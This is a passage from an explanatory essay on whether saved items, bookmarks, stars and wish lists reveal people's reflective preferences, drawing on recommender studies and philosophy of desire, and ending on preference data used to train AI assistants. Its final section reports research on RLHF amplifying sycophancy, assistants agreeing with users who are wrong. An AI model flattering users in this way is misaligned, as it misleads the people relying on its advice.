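| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

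People given ideal-based recommendations clicked less and enjoyed the articles less, but felt better off. Sixty percent of them preferred a random article to the one the models had picked as their ideal. A platform that judged the two systems by clicks would have chosen the one that left people feeling worse off.

Ten of the researchers' eleven predictions, all registered in advance, came true. The exception was that people who received actual-based recommendations were no keener to read similar articles in future. The benefits didn't depend on whether someone had chosen to read the article, but most were modest. The largest gap in ratings was about 0.7 of a point, and the gap for using the service again was less than 0.2.

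Some of the benefit may have come from recommending worthy articles in general rather than from matching each reader's ideals. In the training data, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal score would have scored 65 out of 100, and personalised picks raised this only to 68. Personalisation helped more with actual preferences, raising the score from 52 to 59. The ideal models tended to pick an article of personal finance tips over one about a paternity scandal, and an editor could have made that choice without any data on the reader. A fourth group, all receiving the same worthy article, would have shown how much the personal predictions added.

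The ideal picks also had a larger advantage on ideal scores than the actual picks had on actual scores. Among people in the training study whose two picks differed, the margins were 15 points and 4 points. So the articles the "actual" group read were probably only slightly more tempting than the ideal picks. A large platform has far more data on what tempts people, so its recommendations might beat ideal-based ones by a wider margin on clicks and enjoyment.

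The participants gave their verdicts just after reading, with little time to reflect. Some may have felt they ought to call personal finance a better use of time than gossip. But they had at least read what they were judging, which most people haven't done with the things they save.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn something about people's ideals from how they respond to other content, and that recommendations based on those ideals have benefits which clicks don't capture. But it doesn't show the separate effect of saves, because the actual and ideal models both used the read-now and save-for-later ratings. The save-for-later ratings may have contributed most to predicting ideals, the read-now ratings may have been enough, or the gap between the two may have been the most useful clue. The article's main text doesn't report how much weight each input carried.

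The save-for-later ratings also measured hypothetical saves. Participants used a slider to rate how likely they would be to save each of the 42 articles, so the study avoided the problem of having 974 unsaved items out of 1,000. The ratings also didn't add clutter to a reading list, as real saves can.

Testing the two kinds of ratings separately would be fairly easy, because Khambatta and colleagues have posted their data online and no new participants would be needed. Someone could retrain the ideal models using only the read-now ratings, then only the save-for-later ratings, and compare their errors. If the save-for-later ratings predicted ideal scores better, and the read-now ratings predicted actual scores better, the case for learning from saves would be considerably stronger.

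### Comparing signals with later regret

A direct test would take items people had saved and items they had clicked, and ask them weeks later which they were glad to have come across. Research on regret has done parts of this. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, captured screenshots every five seconds from the phones of 17 Android users for a week. A language model sorted 34,313 of the screenshots by activity, and each evening the participants marked the sessions they regretted.

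The study's 17 participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and content that an algorithm had recommended. Content from accounts they subscribed to came next, so choosing a source in advance didn't rule out regret. The ranking is tentative because the sample was small, and the study compared kinds of viewing, not saves and clicks.

What people had meant to do also mattered, and participants regretted unintentional use most. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time, and regretted those sessions slightly more. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of 86,402 app sessions, found that whether people considered a session meaningful depended on whether they had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. The length of the session made no difference in that study, although Guo and colleagues did find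 a link between duration and regret.

If purpose matters this much, the woman might be less likely to regret the evening if she opened the app to watch the documentary than if the app happened to play it. A service could check this by comparing how people rate the same item when they reach it through their saved list and through the feed. It would have to adjust for prior interest, since people who saved an item were probably keener on it to begin with.

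The timing of the question could also affect the answer. Guo and colleagues cite research by Gilovich and Medvec showing that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. An end-of-day survey is therefore well suited to catching regret about ninety cooking clips. Someone who never watches the documentaries on her list may not regret it that evening, but may regret it a good deal in ten years.

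## What else can a save mean?

An unwatched list is a cause for regret only if its owner saved the films because she wanted to watch them. People save films for many other reasons.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has a star button that works partly as a bookmark and partly as a like. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed 4,370 developers who had recently starred a popular project and asked why. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and 36.7% were using it or had used it. Many gave more than one reason.

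Of the 415 people who starred a project to show appreciation, 293 didn't mention wanting to find it again. A recommender that treated every star as a plan to return to the project could be wrong about more than a third of the people who replied. The question was open-ended, though, so some of the 293 may have had such a plan and not mentioned it. People who already used the project starred it after trying it, which is the opposite order from saving a film to watch later.

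### Comparing options

Some saves are useful for only a few minutes. In *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people, mostly graduate students, to imagine that a good friend was visiting and to pick a film for the two of them to watch. Each participant did this eight times, with a new set of 1,030 films each time. In four of the eight rounds, they could put candidates on a shortlist while they kept browsing.

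People used the shortlist in 224 of the 240 rounds that offered it, and 52 of the 60 preferred having it. They were slightly more satisfied with their choices with it than without it (4.29 out of 5 compared with 4.15), though nobody went on to watch the films. They also took longer to choose, about three minutes instead of two. Several said the list meant they didn't have to remember the candidates.

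The list also changed how people decided. Among the 30 who had the shortlist in their first four rounds, 19 said they collected several good candidates before choosing, and two said they took the first good film they saw. When the same people later chose without the list, only three collected candidates, and 16 took the first good film.

The shortlist also produced more training data. People clicked on or shortlisted 5.7 films per round when they had the list, and clicked on 2.8 when they didn't. To see whether the extra data helped, the researchers trained a separate model on each round, hid the film the person had finally chosen, and had the model rank it among 99 random others. A model scored 1 for ranking the chosen film first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

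| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rounds with a shortlist | 0.119 |
| Rounds without a shortlist | 0.063 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.052 |

The shortlist nearly doubled the score, even though it had nothing to do with anyone's aspirations. People shortlisted about 3.5 films per round and could choose only one, so they rejected nearly three quarters of them. A service that judged saves by follow-through would count most of these saves as failures, although the list had done what people wanted.

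Schnabel and colleagues also set the model to treat shortlisting a film as a better sign of interest than only clicking on it. The score was 0.116, no better than before. The benefit seems to have come from having more signals rather than from giving saves extra weight. But with only a handful of examples per round, the model may have had too little data to benefit from the distinction.

### Keeping things to hand

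People also save things they already use. Abrams, Baecker and Chignell (1998), in *Information Archiving with Bookmarks*, surveyed 322 people, recruited at an internet conference in Toronto, and examined the bookmark files of 50 web users. Some people bookmarked pages to read later, but others wanted a quick way back to the few sites they visited all the time. Over 95% of users with at least 20 bookmarks had saved a search engine or a web directory, and presumably few of them were saving it for later.

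Other saves are a kind of insurance. Someone who bookmarks an emergency plumber may be glad to have the number but hope never to need it, so whether she went back to the page would be a poor test of whether she values the bookmark.

Even when people need a bookmarked page again, they often find it some other way. In *Out of sight and out of mind* (2021), researchers asked 50 people to find particular web pages, including five from each person's own bookmarks. People used the bookmark for only 41 of the 250 bookmarked pages (16%). In 32 of those 41 cases, the bookmark was in plain view in the bar at the top of the browser. Bookmarking didn't make people any better at finding sites they had visited before.

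An unused bookmark is weak evidence that someone has lost interest in a page, since they may have returned to it through a search engine. Services also have no record of many things people keep. Bruce, Jones and Dumais (2004), in *Keeping and Re-Finding Information On the Web*, watched people at work emailing links to themselves, writing them down by hand and printing out whole pages.

A saved list can also be a stock of things to choose from. In a comment on Om Malik's blog, a commenter named Nate, who seems to speak for the read-later app Pocket, says the share of saved items that people open, apparently, is between 10% and 70% depending on the source, and close to half on average. He compares the app to a Netflix queue and says that anyone who treats it as a to-do list would need a lot of free time. Someone who saves 40 articles so that she'll have something good to read on any train journey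 doesn't need to read them all for the list to be useful.

### Waiting for a sale

Online shoppers often put things in a cart and leave without paying. In Kukar-Kinney and Close's *The determinants of consumers' online shopping cart abandonment* (2009), 255 American shoppers reported doing this about a quarter of the time. Those who used their carts to gather information or compare a few options abandoned them more often, much as the film choosers rejected most of their shortlists. Shoppers waiting for a lower price also abandoned their carts more often.

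A shopper who is waiting for a sale may want the item very much. If she saves a lamp at £90 but would pay only £60, the save is good evidence of her taste in lamps but poor evidence that she wants this one at £90. She may also buy it somewhere else. People who waited for sales were much more likely to say they decided to buy from a physical shop instead, and the website would record only an abandoned cart. Part of that link comes from the questionnaire, because one of the three questions about waiting for a sale was about better sales in physical shops.

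Records of shoppers' behavior give this some support. *A model of online shopping cart abandonment* (Kukar-Kinney, Scheinbaum and colleagues, 2022) found that people who viewed clearance pages used their carts more and also abandoned them more. But both results reversed in an alternative statistical model, which the researchers rejected partly because it fitted the data much worse.

Some people add things to their carts for fun or out of boredom. In the 2009 survey, this habit was as strongly linked to abandonment as using the cart for research, and people who did it more also bought online slightly less often. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show that boredom causes abandonment. Still, someone who collects lamps in a cart when bored may care more about collecting them than about any of the lamps.

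### Putting off a no

Saving a product can make people less inclined to buy it. In five experiments, *Intermediate Choice Lists* (Popovich and Hamilton, 2021) found that people were less likely to want to buy a product after putting it on a wish list than when they faced the same choice without the option to delay. The features that mattered most when people listed a product mattered less when they decided whether to buy it. *Marketing Professor Studies Consumer Decision-Making Related to Self-Control, Health Care* (Sanders, 2021) describes this as the difference between attractiveness and practicality.

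In *Do Wish Lists Work?*, Popovich and Hamilton add that people put less effort into their first look at a product than into reconsidering it. This counts against the view that saving is thoughtful and consuming is impulsive. On a shopping site the reverse may well be true, because saving is free and buying costs money. A film on a subscription service costs nothing extra to watch, so these results may not apply to the documentary.

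People may even save something as a gentle way of refusing it. In *The Taming of Desire*, Mead and Patrick had 198 people name the unhealthy snack they most wanted but wished to avoid. Some typed out a plan to tell themselves, whenever they felt the urge, that they could eat it "some other time", while the others made no plan. People who felt free to accept or ignore the plan immediately wanted the snack less, and this drop in desire statistically accounted for their eating less of it over the following week. The plan didn't have this effect on people who were told they had to follow it.

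Mead and Patrick suggest that people who put something off indefinitely conclude that they can't want it very much. In two experiments, postponing a snack to an unspecified time made people pay less attention to it and eat less of it, but postponing it to a specific time did not. People don't choose a time when they press "watch later", so pressing it could have a similar effect.

Nobody in these experiments pressed a save button, and the delay worked mainly for people who were strongly motivated to give the snack up. The idea fits a shopper who saves a pair of trainers she can't afford better than it fits the woman and her documentary. If the shopper saves the trainers to stop herself buying them, her reflective preference is not to buy them, and showing her a page of similar trainers would work against that preference.

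### Who saves, and what they get to see

A few people do much of the saving. In the Toronto survey, 6% of people had no bookmarks, 10% had between one and ten, and 2% had more than 300. If a recommender counts every save equally, it learns mostly from heavy savers, who may save for different reasons than other people. It could instead give each person the same total weight, but it would still learn nothing from people who never save.

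People also can't save what they never see. *Saving and Using Encountered Information* describes interviews with 20 people about the clippings they kept from newspapers and magazines. They usually came across something interesting while reading for other reasons and kept it.

In the film experiment, people saw an average of only 133 of the 1,030 films even with the shortlist, so the other 87% had no chance of being saved. In more than half of the rounds, with or without the list, the film they chose was among the first 5% they saw. The display began with recent, highly rated films, so people may have chosen early films because they liked them best. But if a feed starts out full of cooking clips, the woman will have far more chances to save a clip than a documentary, and a system that learns from her saves may then show her even more clips.

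One-tap saving makes each save less informative. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) apply signalling theory, which holds that a signal is informative to the extent that it is hard to produce without the quality it is meant to indicate. GitHub users can star a project or "watch" it, which sends them notifications about it. Shen and Sood consider watching a clearer sign of interest than starring, but relatively few people do it because they would have to put up with the notifications. Similarly, a service that made saving harder would get fewer careless saves, but also fewer saves to learn from.

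What a save means also depends on who can see it. GitHub shows people's stars to their followers, and some developers star projects to show those followers that they approve. Instagram's saves are more private. According to Stylist, the person who posted something can see that people have saved it, but not who they are. This removes most of the reason to save things for show, though creators can still try to increase the number of saves they get.

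### When saves are rewarded

The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that creators may urge followers to like a post or send a message because they believe the algorithm rewards it. They have the same reason to ask for saves, or to make checklists and packing lists that people will save almost automatically. A caption that ends with "save this for your next trip" may get a save from someone who has no trip planned. In the earlier Bayes example, a small rise in such saves made a save no better evidence than a click.

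There is little public data on how much such requests inflate saves. The best-documented case of people seeking something like a save is GitHub, where stars can bring rewards. In the survey by Borges and Valente, 73% of developers said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Borges and Valente also found that promotion on social media was important for gaining stars, so a heavily promoted project can have more stars than a better one.

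Some people buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes merchants who sell them in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star each other's projects, and companies that give gifts in return for a star. To find fake stars, the researchers looked for accounts that starred a project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at around the same time. They identified 6 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

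Fake stars were at most about 1% of all stars in any month, but in July 2024 about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Many of the projects with campaigns appear to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

Buying stars did little to attract real interest. In a study by He and colleagues, fake stars were associated with a small rise in genuine ones for less than two months, and with fewer genuine ones after that. Shen and Sood tested the effect by adding stars to 100 packages chosen at random from 622 new software packages. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 packages. Three months later, they found no effect on downloads, though the experiment was too small to detect a subtle one.

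These results are hard to reconcile with the 73% who said they considered stars. Developers may have overstated how much stars influence them, or they may have learned to distrust stars since the 2017 survey. Either way, a project's owner can raise its star count considerably without getting more people to use it.

Bought stars are a more extreme problem than a caption asking for saves, but the caption may do more harm to a personalised feed, which mainly needs to predict what one particular user will save. A persuasive caption gets real users to save things they don't value, and the model then learns to predict more of those saves.

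One reply is that a service can rely on saves that are harder to inflate. Evidence from GitHub gives this some support. For 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns, starring made up nearly all of their activity on average, and the accounts as a whole rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or wrote comments. Most of the software packages linked to these campaigns also had no other public package or project relying on them. But people can still inflate signals that are harder to fake. About 7% of the accounts also made many copies of projects, perhaps because some merchants sell copies too. Making saves private would also not stop creators from asking for them.

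### Telling the reasons apart

Services record more than the save itself, and some of these details could help to separate one reason from another.

| Detail | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The save is private | She isn't trying to impress anyone | All saves on the service are private |
| She added a note | She has a use in mind | The item is for someone else |
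| She chose a folder | It belongs to a project or a reference collection | She files everything |
| She came back to it | She is still interested | She is checking the price |
| She deleted it | She has changed her mind | She has finished with it or bought it elsewhere |

Return visits have the most evidence behind them. Pinterest's test supports their use, and Kukar-Kinney and colleagues found that shoppers who returned to an existing cart were less likely to abandon it. The timing of visits could also help show why someone saved an item. If a shopper saves six lamps in ten minutes, buys one and never looks at the others again, she was probably comparing them, and the service can stop showing her lamps.

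Folders are less useful for judging people who save little. In the Toronto survey, about 37% of people left their bookmarks in the order they had made them, and those with fewer than 35 tended not to organise them. People may also not bother to delete what they no longer want. One person complained that weeding out old bookmarks took too much time, so an item may stay on a list long after its owner has stopped caring about it. When someone does delete a film, it would help to know whether they finished it or never started it.

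A service could check these guesses by asking a random sample of users why they saved a particular item, then seeing which details predicted their answers. It would have to ask fairly soon after the save. Borges and Valente left out projects whose latest star was more than six months old, because the person who gave it might no longer remember why.

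## Should a choice made for later count for more than a choice made now?

Even if a service knew that someone had saved something because they sincerely planned to watch it, the service would still have to decide what to recommend when that plan conflicts with what the person chooses at the time of viewing.

A nurse queues eight documentaries on her day off. After each of her next four twelve-hour shifts, she watches a baking contest instead. She was rested when she chose the documentaries, which seems a reason to trust that choice, but she also didn't have to watch them then.

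### The case for the planner

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argued that people differ from other animals in how they relate to their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch the baking contest. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. If you also want that desire to be the one that moves you to act, you have a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no such volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug.

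Frankfurt also describes an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When he gives in, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him. If the nurse feels this way about the baking contest, a service that keeps offering it strengthens a desire she has disowned.

Her queue alone doesn't show that she feels this way. She may be closer to Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, or to his wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If she has never minded what she watches after work, Frankfurt's account gives no reason to rank the queue above the contest. In course notes on the paper from Pomona College, the lecturer also asks why anyone should stop at second-order desires, since the nurse might wish she could stop wanting to be someone who wants documentaries.

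In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that the addiction example misleads people because they already think heroin is bad. In Knobe's reversed version, Sandra finds heroin repellent but wishes she didn't, because her friends use it. People tend to see her aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. In a more neutral case, a student keeps staying up to read about one subject while believing, on reflection, that she should study another. Knobe reports that most people see her unreflective urge as truer to who she is than her reflective belief.

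One can accept all this and still side with the planner. If the student enrols in the subject she chose on reflection, her university should teach her that subject, whatever onlookers think about her true self. But Knobe's cases weaken the analogy between addicts and people who save documentaries and then watch a baking contest, since few people see watching a baking contest as similar to taking heroin.

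Another argument for the planner starts from what is good for a person. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life*, people can get what they actually want and be worse off, so Sidgwick appealed to informed desires instead. Brandt's version, like Arneson's ideally considered preferences, covers desires that would survive full information and sound logic. *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2025) applies a similar standard to recommenders. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues want feeds to follow the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

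These accounts are attractive because they allow for mistakes while still judging a person's life by her own aims. But they don't automatically favour the queue. On her day off the nurse is calm and has more self-control, but she hasn't seen the films and can only guess how she will feel on Thursday. On Thursday she has better information, because she knows how she feels and, after three evenings of the contest, what she will get from it.

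Economists usually give more weight to the choice made for later. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to take in information or carry out their plans. If exhaustion counts as an impairment, an economist following this approach would disregard the nurse's choices on the four evenings and rely on her queue.

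This practice has a simple defence when the cause is present bias. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the nurse wants Thursday's film to be a documentary. She disagrees only on Thursday evening, so she favours the documentary on more days than she opposes it. The obvious objection is that she has to stay awake for the film only on Thursday. But she enjoys any benefits of the film on the other days too, so her Thursday preference shouldn't automatically win either.

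### Is there a rational self to uncover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject the whole practice. In their view, it assumes that human psychology distorts the choices of a perfectly rational agent inside each person. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent, and they argue that an inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which one was the mistake.

One of their examples is an experiment in which students who were given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose either a mug or money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Likewise, the conflict between the nurse's queue and what she chooses in the evenings doesn't show which one is mistaken.

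In their main thought experiment, a man called Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error in reasoning by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

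A nurse with the same powers would know exactly what she would learn from the documentary and how much the contest would relax her. She might still find neither evening better and watch whatever was at the top of the page.

Passing influences can also affect choices made for later. Infante and colleagues point out that in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, people who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, even for the following week.

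This criticism also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which treats what a thoughtful "system 2" prefers as what users want. Infante and colleagues suggest that the reflective part of the mind evolved later and mostly helps when the automatic part runs into difficulty. If so, there is little reason to expect the reflective part to have a full set of preferences of its own. They allow that a two-part model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. It might equally suit people who repeatedly delete and reinstall the same app.

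The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends correcting preferences in this way, replied with the example of someone who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it immediately. We can work out that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational, without imagining a second person inside her. *The econ within or the econ above* develops this reply by treating rationality as coherence among someone's attitudes rather than the output of a special mental process.

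The reply works well if the nurse goes to bed annoyed with herself every night. Her plans, her regrets and her beliefs about the films would then agree, and only her evening choices would conflict with them. If she has no regrets, the reply is much less helpful, because she could make her attitudes just as consistent by deleting the queue.

Sugden proposes giving people opportunities and respecting what they choose, without looking for preferences behind their choices. This is hard to do on a home page, because the service has to put something first. Thaler and Sunstein argue similarly that a cafeteria director can't avoid influencing customers, because some food has to go at the front. The service could let the nurse set the order herself, but she would later be using it in a different mood from the one she set it in.

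### Tiredness, borrowed ideals and pleasure

Other objections to the planner don't depend on whether anyone has an inner rational self. The most practical is that people don't allow for tiredness when they plan. At noon on her day off, the nurse may picture a free evening and forget the shift that comes before it. If she had remembered how a shift feels, she might have advised herself to choose the contest at nine o'clock.

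However, she may still want the documentaries when she is rested, so tiredness is only a reason to postpone them. If she only opens the service late after work, it has no record of what she chooses when she is rested. It could offer the queue on her next free morning. If she ignores it then too, the case for the queue becomes much weaker.

People may also borrow their ideals from others, as Sandra does from her friends. The nurse may have queued the films because the doctors on her ward talk about them. But people pick up most of their tastes from others, and she may have started watching the baking contest because her sister does. A fairer test is whether she would keep a film in her queue if she knew where the wish came from and that nobody would ever ask whether she had seen it.

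Pleasure is part of a good life, and readers in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues enjoyed articles less when a model chose articles to match the readers' ideals. A defender of the planner can reply that the planner values pleasure too. Her long-run calculation includes all of Thursday's enjoyment but gives it no extra weight for coming first. But a queue may not reflect that calculation. Someone filling it may list what she thinks she ought to see and leave out the contest because she knows she will watch it anyway.

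So the queue shouldn't count for more just because the nurse made it in advance. It should count for more if she chose with a realistic idea of her evenings, or if she dislikes how she spends them now. Her evening choices should count for more if she still makes them when she is rested and doesn't want to change. A service can observe some of this, but it would probably have to ask her whether she wants to change.

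### Four things a save might express

The arguments for the planner are not all about the same attitude. Frankfurt's argument is about what people want to want, while the economists' is about what they want for later. Someone can also judge a film valuable without wanting to see it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers consider desires and judgements of goodness very different. Being glad afterwards to have seen the film is another attitude, because it depends on what the film turns out to be like.

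In each of these cases, the nurse's save fits one of the four and none of the others:

| Attitude | What she saves | Why the other three are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting it for later | A trashy horror film, for Friday night | She thinks it is rubbish, wishes she didn't like horror, and will regret the nightmares |
| Wanting to want it | A jazz concert, because her husband loves jazz and she wishes she did | She doesn't plan to watch it, doesn't think it is especially good, and would be bored |
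| Judging it valuable | A film about a famine, because she thinks it is important | She doesn't want to watch it or wish she did, and would come away only upset |
| Being glad afterwards | A film about bees, to please a friend who sent it | She had no interest in it, but plays it by accident months later and loves it |

In the last case, the save predicts that she'll be glad of the film only by luck, because she hasn't seen it yet. Saves that people make after trying something, like many GitHub stars, are better evidence that they're glad of it.

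None of these saves reveals a reflective preference, which requires both wanting something and being content to want it. She would rather not want the horror film, and she doesn't want to watch the other three when she saves them. Yet in the service's records, all four look the same as a save of something she sincerely wants to see.

Different measures also capture different attitudes. Follow-through mainly tests wanting something for later, so it would favour the horror film. Khambatta and colleagues' "ideal" slider comes closest to measuring wanting to want, so it would favour the jazz. A survey asking whether a film was worth her time mixes judging it valuable with being glad of it. Researchers who check saves against just one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether saves are good evidence, depending on which measure they choose.

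### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Following reflective choices can have drawbacks even when those choices are sincere. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

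Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They described the emotions in each one and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to an opposing group and how the tweet affected their view of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically vary.

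| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, overall | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The newest-first list of tweets depended on whom people followed, which is an aspirational signal, while Twitter's algorithm predicted engagement such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets, so its advantage must have come from other subjects. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two kinds of signal, because the newest-first list sorted tweets from followed accounts by time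 rather than quality.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline was selected to match people's stated wishes, so the better match is not a finding. But it also contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than the algorithm's choices.

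The timeline based on what readers chose to see was less partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by their political opponents and attacks on their own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. The new timeline also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the algorithm's.

People don't always favour their own group on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group. People may endorse political loyalty on reflection more than they endorse racial or religious bias. If so, a recommender can't remove political bias by ranking according to what people say they want.

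The audit has limits. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to recommend. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row isn't deep reflection. Their answers expressed what they wanted to see in future, as saves do, but they weren't saves.

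There may be a way to reduce this drawback. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an opposing group, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. Users had only three possible answers, so ties were common and there were many chances to do this. But the adjustment relies on a value that the researchers chose rather than one that users expressed. Clicks would rarely reveal such a value either because, as Lazar and colleagues point out, people may care about democratic debate but never get a choice on a platform that would show it. They propose recommenders that represent users' values in ordinary language instead.

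### Can preferences justify recommendations at all?

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges an assumption behind the whole debate so far, that a recommender benefits people by giving them what they prefer once it has identified the right preferences. It argues that researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that they rely on economic theories which behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. On this view, replacing clicks with saves would still leave recommenders with a poorly justified measure.

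According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman denies that well-being consists of satisfying preferences, but thinks preferences can be good evidence of it when people are well informed and judge their own interests without distortion. As a partial answer, a recommender could use saves as evidence of well-being, along with clicks and later ratings.

Its designers would still need some idea of what the evidence is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of a good life into those based on pleasure, those based on desires and those that list several goods. The nurse's evenings with the baking contest may be very good for her if only pleasure counts. If knowledge is one of the listed goods, the documentaries would do her some good whether or not she wants to watch them.

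Recommenders also influence the preferences they are supposed to measure. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites Wagner and others, who make this argument about algorithms. If the service shows the nurse more documentaries because she saved eight, she will have more chances to save a ninth, and its prediction will look more accurate than it was.

*From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) instead proposes basing recommenders on the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. By that standard, the service might help the nurse more by making her queue easy to find and turning off autoplay than by trying to work out which programme she truly wants.

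## What do the ratings used to train assistants record?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new answer each time instead of picking from existing items as a recommender does. Its developers still need evidence of which answers people want, and much of it comes from *preference data*, records of which answers people chose, rated or kept.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to send his brother an angry message about an unpaid loan. The assistant could tell him he is right to be angry and draft the message, or it could ask what he hopes to achieve and suggest waiting a day. The person comparing these answers will normally choose the better one before the brother has heard anything.

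### How choices become behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The assistant writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge chooses the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that judges choose.
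3. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a judge will prefer answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

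If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a judge prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 60% of judges prefer the answer that drafts the angry message, its score should end up about 0.41 higher than the other answer's. The gap will be the same whether those judges thought the message was wise or just enjoyed reading a supportive answer.

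Training against the scores can then turn a slight preference into a strong one. Shapira and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here β measures how hard the developers push for high scores, and has nothing to do with the β of present bias. Suppose the assistant can give only those two answers, and drafts the message 20% of the time before training. With a gap of 0.41, this is what happens as β rises:

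| β | How often the assistant drafts the message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The same arithmetic would amplify a preference for caution. If 60% of judges preferred the answer that suggests waiting, and β were 5, the assistant would draft the message only 3% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues study *sycophancy*, the tendency of assistants to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a false belief score higher, on average, than answers that correct it. Under heavy training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it. In their computational experiments, such gaps in scores were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up.

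### Who does the judging

A paid rater, the user or another model may give the rating, usually with little information about how the assistant's advice turned out.

| Judge | What they judge | What they know about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | An answer to someone else, or to a prompt they wrote for the job | Usually nothing |
| User pressing a thumb | An answer to their own question | Whatever has happened by then |
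| Another model | Any answer, often against written principles | Nothing, unless someone supplies it |

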